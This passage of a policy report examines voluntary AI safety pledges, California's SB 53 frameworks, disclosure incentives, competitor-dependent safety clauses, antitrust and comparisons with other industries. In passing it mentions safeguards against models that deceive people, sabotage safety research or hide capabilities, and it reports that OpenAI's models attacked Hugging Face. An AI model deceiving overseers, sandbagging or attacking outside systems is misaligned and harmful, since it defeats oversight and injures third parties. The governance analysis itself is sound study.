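| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 23% |

The best result, for marking audio and image output, is partly an artifact of the scoring, because the half of the companies that don't build audio or image models received credit anyway. The average among the eight that do build them was 84%. The lowest result, for protecting model weights, is uncertain because Palantir has a score of zero in one place and full marks in another. That discrepancy accounts for the whole difference from the 17% average given in the study's abstract. Protecting model weights ranks last with either score.

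The individual indicators are a better guide to goodwill than the averages. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps sell the models, but only five published safety evaluations that satisfied the scorers. Only Anthropic and OpenAI could show that they shared non-public information with the government, and they got the point for agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, test their models.

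A low score doesn't prove that a company broke a commitment. Seven of the eight commitments included no promise to publish evidence, and a company may have good security that it prefers not to describe. The scores can also be too generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organizations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents child sexual exploitation from being detected. The study also can't show whether the pledge changed companies' behavior. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies, but many of them may have followed these practices before they signed.

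In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of experts judges each company's public documents and survey answers and assigns letter grades. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade in the December 2025 edition, a C+. One objection is that the institute campaigns for limits on AI development and chose both the panel and the topics. Another is that a company can improve its grade by answering the survey, and outsiders can't verify many of the answers. The overall grade also combines so many practices that it doesn't show which promises a company has kept.

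### How a safety framework works, and what SB 53 adds

A safety framework is a promise in the form "if a model can do this, we will do that". The company chooses which severe risks to look for, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, sets a capability threshold for each, and tests new models against these thresholds. If a model crosses one, the framework calls for particular safeguards before the company releases the model or, at some thresholds, before it continues development. A framework also describes who inside the company decides and how the company can revise the rules. Some frameworks include clauses that depend on what competitors do.

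Before 2026, a company that broke its own framework risked only criticism. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and forbids them from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. A company that violates either requirement can be fined. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

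The law also requires a framework to cover certain subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the security of unreleased model weights. Large developers must now describe their security practices, which 11 of the 16 companies in the compliance study had apparently not done. But each company still decides how strict its thresholds are and which safeguards it promises. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, describes the duty as adopting a plan of one's choice and "changing it as needed, but not violating or lying about it".

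### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, Johnston's group made the first public attempt to use this part of the law when it filed a complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the complaint concerned safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its true capabilities.

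OpenAI said in its defense that its ambiguous rule covered only models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the framework didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

Even on OpenAI's reading, someone had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI said that its tests had shown none and that its internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed. But it acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure this ability and relies on proxy tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI may have been right about the model, but it wrote and interpreted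 the rule, designed the tests and judged the results.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state law but could not confirm or deny any investigation. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI centered on the Hugging Face attack, a much more visible event. A case about GPT-5.3-Codex would be harder to win because SB 53 makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that can point to an ambiguous sentence has a good chance of qualifying for the exception.

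Companies have a reason to write vague frameworks, because it is harder to show that a company has broken a vague commitment. The Midas Project could bring its complaint only because OpenAI had linked a specific threshold to specific safeguards. If the framework had promised "appropriate measures" for risky models, nobody could have shown that OpenAI broke it. Wang and colleagues found similar problems in the White House commitments and recommend that pledges state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it.

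### How to read a pledge

Five checks are enough to tell whether a clause in a pledge would constrain a company that no longer wanted to keep it.

1. Does it name an act, such as publishing a document, instead of an aim?
2. Does it set a date, or an event such as a model's release?
3. Can someone outside the company see whether the act took place?
4. Does it contain an exit clause that lets the company stop?
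5. Does a breach cost the company anything?

The table applies the checks to a strong clause from Seoul and a weak one from the 2023 White House text.

| Check | Publish a safety framework by the next summit (2024) | "advancing privacy, protecting children" (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Named act | Yes | No |
| Date | Yes, February 2025 | No |
| Outside check | Anyone can see whether the document exists, but not whether the company follows it | None that would settle an argument |
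| Exit clause | None for the deadline, though the company can revise its framework later | The pledge lapses once regulations cover the same issues |
| Cost of breach | Criticism in 2025; now a fine for large developers in California | Criticism, if anyone could show a breach |

The newer pledges fall between these two. Outsiders could confirm that a company had kept the Accord's promise to designate a board committee if the company announced the members, but the promise has no deadline. The Paris Call's promise of a public repository can also be checked, and it has no deadline either. If the repository is still empty at the end of 2027, the signatories will not have missed a deadline, but the delay would suggest that the promise meant little.

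A pledge without an exit clause isn't necessarily stronger, because a company can stop acting on it while its name stays on the list of signatories. The list is therefore nearly useless for telling which companies still follow the pledge. A clause that requires companies to announce when they leave at least makes their withdrawal public.

Safety frameworks make changes in a company's commitments easier to track. When a large developer changes its thresholds, a watchdog can compare the old and new versions and read the company's reasons. But a developer could avoid this scrutiny by reinterpreting a sentence without changing it, as the Midas Project believes OpenAI did, so the watchdog also has to read the system cards.

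### The five questions

| Question | Joint pledges | Safety frameworks under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that the duty applies? | There is no duty; the company decides whether to sign | The law, based on computing power and revenue; the company decides whether a model has crossed a threshold |
| Who holds the evidence? | The company | The company |
| Who writes the account? | The company; under the Accord, an auditor also reports to its board | The company |
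| Who can check it? | Anyone, for the few acts that are visible from outside | Anyone who compares the framework with the system cards; the attorney general in an investigation |
| What follows refusal? | Criticism | Up to $1 million per violation |

### Whether pledges lead to law

Politicians have often presented pledges as a first step toward regulation. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as steps that companies could take while the administration moved "urgently on regulatory action". The original announcement, which AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reproduces, also mentioned an executive order in preparation and plans for bipartisan legislation. The 2026 Accord says more cautiously that "it may make sense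 to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

Companies promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and less than two years later California required large developers to do so. Legislators could see from existing frameworks that the requirement was workable, and companies that had already written one had less reason to claim that it would ruin them. Nobody can know whether California would have passed the same law without the pledge, but the pledge probably made the law easier to pass.

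Washington's record supports the opposite view. President Biden's executive order was rescinded, and the 2023 commitments remained in place with nobody responsible for monitoring them. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) observes that the White House then apparently "went in the other direction" with the AI Responsibility Accord, as calls for regulation grew. It also notes that Trump described the Accord as corporate "self-policing". Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company appear to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing.

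Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, made a similar objection to the Paris Call. He told Global News that he had nothing against its content but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up, because "it hasn't worked before". His objection fits the 2023 commitments well but is too sweeping for Seoul, where a pledge preceded a law.

A pledge seems most likely to lead to a law when it names something a legislature can copy into a statute. Publishing a framework is easy to define and verify. The Accord's outside audit would be harder to write into law, because legislators would first have to decide who appoints the auditor, what standard a company must meet and who can read the result.

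## What could end cooperation at several developers at once

Most of the leading companies share a good deal about their models, even though no law makes a developer admit outside testers and breaking a pledge has few consequences. The standard economic explanation for this kind of openness also helps predict when several companies would stop sharing at the same time.

### Why a company discloses anything

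In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published an argument now known as unravelling. In it, a seller knows how good its product is but buyers don't. The seller can prove the quality or stay silent, but it can't lie. Buyers take silence as a sign of low quality, so almost every seller ends up disclosing its quality.

Suppose five developers sell models to similar customers, who pay more for safer ones. If customers knew how safe each model was, they would pay $50 million for the safest and $40 million, $30 million, $20 million and $10 million for the others. If nobody publishes test results, customers can't tell the models apart and pay the average, $30 million, for each. The safest developer therefore publishes its results to get $50 million. Customers will now pay only $25 million, the average for the other four, so the developer with the $40 million model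 gains by publishing too. The average then falls to $20 million, and the third developer publishes, followed by the fourth. Only the developer with the least safe model stays silent, and customers can tell from its silence that its model is the least safe.

If AI companies worked like this, governments would hardly need disclosure laws. But the argument fails under several conditions that are common in AI.

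If publishing costs each developer $8 million, in staff time, lawsuits or help to competitors, the top three still publish. The fourth would earn 20 − 8 = $12 million by publishing and $15 million by staying silent alongside the worst, so it stops. If the cost rises to $12 million, the third developer also stops publishing, because 30 − 12 = $18 million is less than the $20 million average of the bottom three. An industry-wide rise in costs can therefore stop several developers from publishing at once, starting with those whose results are mediocre, even if no developer's model has become worse.

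Disclosure can hurt developers. Chatham House, a British research institute, notes that they have strong commercial incentives to withhold information about what their systems can do, and security reasons not to reveal those systems' weaknesses. California has also used OpenAI's own count of incidents against the company in court.

Customers may also doubt whether a silent company has any test results to reveal. If they thought half of all developers never ran the tests, they would see silence as weaker evidence of a bad result and would pay a silent company about $26 million. The developers with the $10 million and $20 million models could then pass as untested and earn more than they would by disclosing their results. This doubt also gives companies a reason not to run a test whose result might be bad.

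Finally, customers and governments have to react when a company doesn't disclose. The companies at the bottom of the latest Foundation Model Transparency Index went on selling their models. If customers choose models by price and ability, and governments don't treat a missing system card as a warning, a company loses nothing by staying silent. The assumption that sellers can't lie is also doubtful, because outsiders can check only part of what a system card contains.

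### When each company waits for the other

In the unravelling argument, each company's choice is separate, but developers also watch each other. A simple game with two companies, A and B, shows why this matters. Each can disclose its safety problems fully or hold back. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's, in arbitrary units.

| | B discloses | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
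| A discloses | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A holds back | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Two companies each do best if both disclose, because they learn from each other's failures and governments trust the industry. A company that discloses alone gets a payoff of 0, because it attracts all the scrutiny while its competitor looks safe by comparison. If neither discloses, each gets a payoff of 2, which is better than disclosing alone.

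Whether A should disclose depends on the probability *p* it assigns to B disclosing. Disclosing gives A an expected payoff of 4*p*, and holding back gives 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Disclosing is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. A company will therefore disclose if it is 75% sure that its competitor will.

Suppose a price war raises the reward for holding back while the other company discloses, from 3 to 3.5. The confidence each company needs that the other will disclose then rises from 67% to 80%. Two companies that were each 75% sure would now both hold back without communicating, even though both would still prefer mutual disclosure. If the reward rose above 4, holding back would be better whatever the other company did, so reassurance would not help.

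That last version resembles the usual account of an AI race. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes earlier work by Amanda Askell and colleagues, who describe a race to the bottom on safety as a collective action problem in which everyone would gain from cooperation but each thinks it would do better by defecting. The difference matters for policy because companies that fear being the only one to disclose need good evidence about their competitors, while a penalty is needed for those that would hold back anyway.

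In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose shared safety standards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its autumn pause in training put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other labs apply comparable standards.

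OpenAI also published perplexity figures on its models' progress, to help the industry agree on a common measure. Perplexity captures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. But outsiders can't verify the figures, which come from OpenAI's internal code, and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between labs. A competitor that already doubted OpenAI would therefore have little reason to trust it more.

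### Safety policies that depend on competitors

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written conditions about competitors into their safety policies. OpenAI's condition is in its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI says also covers practices that go beyond legal requirements.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company may loosen its safeguards in a risk area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust only if

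- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support this claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when it appeared. Its conditions are fairly demanding, and the public acknowledgement would give outsiders an unusually clear signal. But OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions, and being "more protective" than a careless competitor can still be a low standard. The clause may also change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a revision was under way, although OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the framework on 1 September.

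Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped the commitment to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Firstpost reports that Anthropic attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the February version the most significant update to the policy so far.

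Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit to following the recommendations alone.

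It makes three commitments that depend on competitors. Two concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress.

1. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
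2. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay until it can.
3. If a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

A competitor's actions have different effects under OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's second commitment. The table covers only cases where the competitor's model is capable enough for both policies to apply.

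| What the competitor does | OpenAI's clause | Anthropic's second commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Shows that its safeguards are strong | No loosening | Anthropic must match them, if the other competitors are also careful |
| Releases the model with plainly weak safeguards | OpenAI may loosen, with a public notice | The duty to match lapses |
| Stops publishing anything useful about its safeguards | No loosening unless OpenAI can confirm a weakness another way | The duty probably lapses for lack of strong evidence |

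The last row matters most here. If a competitor merely disclosed less, OpenAI would have no grounds to loosen its safeguards, because it needs proof that the competitor's are weak. Anthropic's duty to delay depends on proof that competitors' safeguards are strong, so the same silence could release it from that duty. One company's quiet withdrawal of information could therefore weaken safeguards at another. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack enough information to know which scenario applies and will have to use its judgment.

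A chain of events could start with a third developer releasing a highly capable model that is also very good at hacking and has weak safeguards. Anthropic would then no longer be clearly ahead or able to say that all its competitors are careful, so its duties to delay under the first two commitments would end. OpenAI would confirm that the third developer's safeguards are weak and announce looser safeguards of its own against cyber misuse, though still stricter than the third developer's. Anthropic would then have less reason to keep expensive safeguards that neither competitor has. Every step would be honest and within the written policies. The third developer might never have promised anything, like the large Chinese developers that signed none of the four joint pledges.

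Neither policy lets safeguards fall without limit. OpenAI has to keep its safeguards above the competitor's, and Anthropic states that it would strongly consider a pause even where its commitments don't call for one. The clauses also concern safeguards and delays, not publication. Anthropic's new policy increased disclosure in some respects. It introduced Risk Reports, which describe the company's overall level of risk, and the July version lets outside reviewers of these reports publish their criticisms, except for confidential information.

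A company can therefore become more open about its risks while promising less about containing them. This is much better than silence for a government that relies on the reports, but trust may still suffer. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and asked why anyone else should make such commitments if Anthropic couldn't. In terms of the game, each company's estimate of *p* fell.

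### Who can change a company's policy

Voluntary disclosure also depends on a few people inside each company. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates makes all final decisions under the Preparedness Framework. A Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the framework, but the company's leadership appoints the group's members and can decide without them. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

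Anthropic's chief executive has less freedom on paper. He and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, and the trust was created to elect a majority of its directors. Since April 2026 the trust can also request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. The policy's terms do not let the trust veto changes to it.

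OpenAI and Anthropic are both public-benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. This duty gives directors a defense if they publish something that hurts sales, but it doesn't require them to publish, and under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce it.

Founders have more direct control at other developers. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority at Alphabet, Google's parent, and Elon Musk controls SpaceXAI. As listed companies, Alphabet and Meta must tell investors about material risks to the business, but a dangerous capability that never threatens earnings may not count as one. Ordinary shareholders who wanted more safety disclosure could not outvote the founders.

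The clearest case of a new owner cutting disclosure is Twitter, which ended free data access for researchers after Musk bought it. In the best-known leadership crisis at an AI developer, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, he returned within days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. OpenAI still published safety work afterward, including the first version of its Preparedness Framework the following month. But the episode casts doubt on how far a board can use its formal power to overrule a chief executive when employees and investors side with him.

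The larger reversals at AI companies happened without a change of chief executive, so a planner watching only for such changes would have missed them. Dario Amodei ran Anthropic both when it made its pause commitment and when it dropped it. Musk controlled xAI both when it promised transparency in Seoul and when it released Grok 4 without a system card. OpenAI reversed itself in the other direction under Altman. It opposed California's legislation in 2024 but has since called for the state to strengthen its AI safety laws, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

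A new leader at one company is a more plausible starting point for a wider end to cooperation than new leaders at several companies at once, which would be an unlikely coincidence. A change at one company could spread because the others would have to revise their expectations of it, and Anthropic would have to reconsider whether all its competitors are careful.

### Pressure from governments

Governments can influence several developers at once more easily than any investor can. The White House reportedly asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to delay UK AISI's access in autumn 2026. Most leading Western developers are American, so a single administration can make cooperation with foreign institutes unattractive for all of them.

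An administration can also weaken disclosure without asking developers to stop. President Trump told the UN General Assembly that warnings about AI safety were a "hoax", according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). He has also rejected a slowdown, saying it would let China get ahead, InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports. If the most important audience treats bad safety results as exaggeration, a company gains less by publishing good ones, and the unravelling argument is much weaker. Chatham House expects geopolitical rivalry to limit cooperation on both sides. It argues that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights, and that American pressure could weaken the EU's Code of Practice.

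Government pressure doesn't always reduce disclosure. In September Governor Newsom ordered state officials to speed up independent oversight of AI companies, and the White House summoned the heads of the leading labs the day after OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Washington reportedly restricted Britain's access the same month. When governments make conflicting demands, a company will probably satisfy the government that can harm it most, which for American developers is usually their own.

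### The rise in cooperation after summer 2026

Cooperation increased in several respects in 2026, although the theory might predict less of it when competition is as intense as it was that year. OpenAI and Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators, and OpenAI asked for a stricter SB 53. In September, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's call for slower development. OpenAI and Anthropic also began negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercial models, according to Fladgate.

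Some of this cooperation was clearly a response to scrutiny. OpenAI made its request about SB 53 a month after it admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, and Amodei cited the same attack in his essay. Promises made at such a time require little of developers and may protect them from rules they would like less.

Scrutiny is not the whole explanation, because OpenAI had already called for compulsory government testing on 2 June, before the attack. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposed that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before release, but have no power to block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, a company could release the model without penalty. The paper also asked Congress to override state laws on the same risks. OpenAI was asking for a rule that it could accept and that would also bind its competitors.

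In the disclosure game, a company that expects to suffer by disclosing alone should want a law that makes the others disclose too. The same reasoning explains how Anthropic could drop a pledge to act alone and then lobby for rules that apply to everyone. So even when a company's support for regulation is sincere, a government may learn little from it about what the company would do if the regulation failed to pass.

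Some of the cooperation took substantial computing power or time, which makes it more credible. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and, according to InfoCom, said the delay was unrelated to security incidents. These are the companies' own accounts of their motives, but such a delay is hard to explain as publicity alone when competitors can use the time.

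The agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic would bind both companies more firmly than a pledge, and it builds on a trial they ran in 2025. But it would cover only models already on sale, not the internal ones that outsiders know least about.

The endorsements of a slower pace are weaker evidence. Musk supported Amodei in September, and in November his company argued in an appeals court that California could not make it describe its training data. A leader can want slower development and still oppose compulsory disclosure, so support for one is little evidence of support for the other. Zuckerberg didn't endorse a slower pace. He argued that labs already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace, which, if true, would make much of the new cooperation unnecessary.

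On balance, the evidence suggests that developers are cooperating largely in response to scrutiny. Leading companies also want rules that bind their competitors, and that motive is likely to last. It is too early to be confident, because only about five months have passed since the Hugging Face attack, and politicians, courts and journalists have watched OpenAI closely throughout. Better evidence will come when public attention has moved on and the first embedded assessments are due for renewal.

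### Antitrust law and cooperation on safety

Companies that want to cooperate on safety must also consider antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing on prices or limits to output. In his essay, Amodei asked the US government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Felstead had argued a year earlier that even a small chance of legal action could deter labs from useful cooperation, such as testing each other's models or sharing reports of near misses.

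Officials were unsympathetic to the AI industry's request for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an exemption together (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought the combination would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, objected for the same reason. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes similar doubts in Congress, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

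The companies also disagree about whether they need an antitrust waiver to work together on safety. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver, though he gave no details of the work. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, took a similar view of the law. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any lab that had a concern.

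The antitrust risk depends on what the companies want to agree on. A 2014 policy statement from the two federal antitrust agencies says that sharing technical information about cyber threats is unlikely to be a problem. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* considers the statement a useful model for sharing information about vulnerabilities, but not necessarily for agreements about the pace of development or release dates. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat such an agreement as a restriction of output, and that existing legal protections for joint research cover it only in part. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors about this harder case, in which competitors agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities.

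None of this prevents a company from publishing a system card or admitting a government tester, since neither requires an agreement with a competitor. Ferguson's suspicion is no excuse for withholding information from the public. The law matters more for the conditional clauses. Anthropic can't know whether its competitors' safeguards are strong unless they tell it about models that may still be in development, and cautious lawyers will hesitate to allow that exchange. An outside assessor or a government institute could collect the information from each company separately and report only whether the safeguards met a standard. That would reduce the legal risk but bring back the problem of access.

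Public statements carry some risk too. In September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. Even if the case fails, it gives lawyers at all four companies a reason to advise their chief executives to say less in public.

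## How voluntary cooperation ended or lasted in other industries

Frontier developers have given outside testers access and signed safety pledges only since about 2023, so their record is too short to show how long such cooperation lasts, but other industries have longer ones. Twitter dropped several voluntary arrangements within months of changing owners. American chemical companies adopted a safety code that nobody enforced, while pilots and nuclear operators have shared their mistakes for more than forty years.

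### Twitter under a new owner

When Elon Musk bought Twitter, which he later renamed X, on 27 October 2022, the company was doing three things that no law required. It let researchers collect public posts in bulk for free, published a transparency report twice a year, and had signed the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation, a set of voluntary promises about false information online.

All three arrangements lapsed within seven months. On 2 February 2023 Twitter announced that it would end free access to its data, and at the end of March it introduced paid plans that most academics could not afford. In April it published a short blog post in place of its usual transparency report. In late May Thierry Breton, then a European commissioner, said that the company had left the Code. All three arrangements depended on the same owner, so they were not separate safeguards.

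X faced no penalty for leaving the Code. The EU could act on data access only because a new law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), required the largest platforms to give researchers access to public data.

| Event | Date | Months since Twitter announced the end of free access (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| The DSA begins to apply to X | August 2023 | 7 |
| The European Commission opens an investigation | December 2023 | 11 |
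| The Commission fines X | 5 December 2025 | 34 |
| X announces its appeal | 20 February 2026 | 37 |
| The Commission accepts X's plan to comply | 15 July 2026 | 41 |
| X's deadline for carrying out the plan | January 2027 | 47 |

The European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, lists three breaches: the sale of misleading "blue checkmarks", an unreliable public archive of advertisements, and barriers to researchers. The checkmark breach was unrelated to the earlier withdrawals. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, researchers could no longer get X's data independently, and the procedure for requesting it was full of obstacles.

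The regulators look faster counting from when the DSA began to apply to X, but the fine still took 27 months and didn't restore researchers' access. Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE* (2026) reports that X has six months to carry out the plan the Commission accepted in July. If X meets that deadline, researchers will have waited almost four years.

X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine, alleging an "incomplete and superficial investigation" (TAG24, *Elon Musk's X appeals EU's 120-million-euro fine over alleged online content violations*). In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support the appeal (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). A regulator that tries to compel disclosure from an American company may therefore also face opposition from the US government.

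One company's example doesn't show that new owners usually cut disclosure. Twitter also needed money after the sale and could charge for its data, so Musk's views may not have been the main cause. The case does show that several voluntary arrangements can end together quickly, and that a law can be slow to restore even one of them.

### A chemical industry code without penalties

American chemical companies kept their voluntary program going, but it's doubtful how much the program changed their behavior. Their trade association started it, under the name Responsible Care, in October 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Most people didn't distinguish between companies, so careless companies also harmed the careful ones.

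King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* describes the program's first decade. Every member of the association had to adopt six codes with more than 100 management practices, but the codes set no targets for emissions. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less office paper. Each company's chief executive signed a yearly self-assessment, which no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members called the program a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

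King and Lenox compared members with non-members between 1987 and 1996, using data on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. The data came from the Toxic Release Inventory, to which American factories must report their emissions by law. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a facility of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each facility by how far above or below that level it was.

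Members polluted more than comparable firms when the program began, and over the next six years they improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with its own record before and after it joined or left. Few firms joined or left during the period, so that test had little data. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about claiming that the program made members worse, but more confident that it didn't make them better. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so the program would have looked like a success without the comparison to non-members.

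Membership may well have prevented some accidents, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership cut serious accidents by 69%, or about 3 per 100 plants a year. But the slides for the study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, show that member plants had more accidents than other plants, 1.59 per 100 a year against 1.12. The 69% comes from a statistical model that estimates members would have had 4.31 without the program, nearly four times the rate of non-members, and the result is significant only at the 10% level. Matching member plants with similar non-members gave a smaller reduction, 0.66 per 100.

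Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also report that member plants did not reduce their toxic pollution, which agrees with King and Lenox. They attribute the difference between accidents and pollution to how much the company gained from reducing each. Fewer accidents mean lower insurance and liability costs, and managers can prevent many accidents by paying attention. Cutting pollution often requires expensive equipment and may earn the company nothing where no law limits the chemical.

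King and Lenox suspected that such programs need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". The association partly met this condition in 2005, when it made third-party certification compulsory. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no significant effect on emissions at 821 plants. Neither result proves that certification was useless. It may have had no detectable effect because the codes described management practices, so a certifier could confirm that a company followed them even if its emissions had not fallen. The audits under the White House Accord have a similar weakness.

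The program did protect the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the program began. Members thus gained some protection from each other's mistakes whether or not they cut their own pollution.

### Why pilots kept reporting

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain near Washington after its pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. NASA (2021) recounts that a United crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told United, but the company had no system for warning other airlines.

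The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting program in 1975. After six months it had received no reports, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The airline pilots' union said the program could work only if someone other than the FAA received the information. In April 1976 the FAA and NASA started the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the FAA pays for and NASA runs. The system has since received more than 1.5 million reports, according to Boldmethod, an aviation training site.

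NASA removes names and other identifying details before it passes a report on. Federal rules, which NASA (2016) quotes, also bar the FAA from using the reports to punish anyone, unless they concern an accident or a crime. A pilot who breaks a rule by mistake and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty or license suspension, under conditions that the FAA Safety Briefing (2010) sets out. Reporting is therefore in a pilot's own interest.

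The system also doesn't depend on airlines' goodwill the way AI incident reporting depends on developers'. Pilots, mechanics and controllers can report to NASA directly, so new management at an airline couldn't stop them by changing company policy. Airlines run their own programs too. The FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* counts 767 of them at 262 operators.

### Why nuclear operators let each other in

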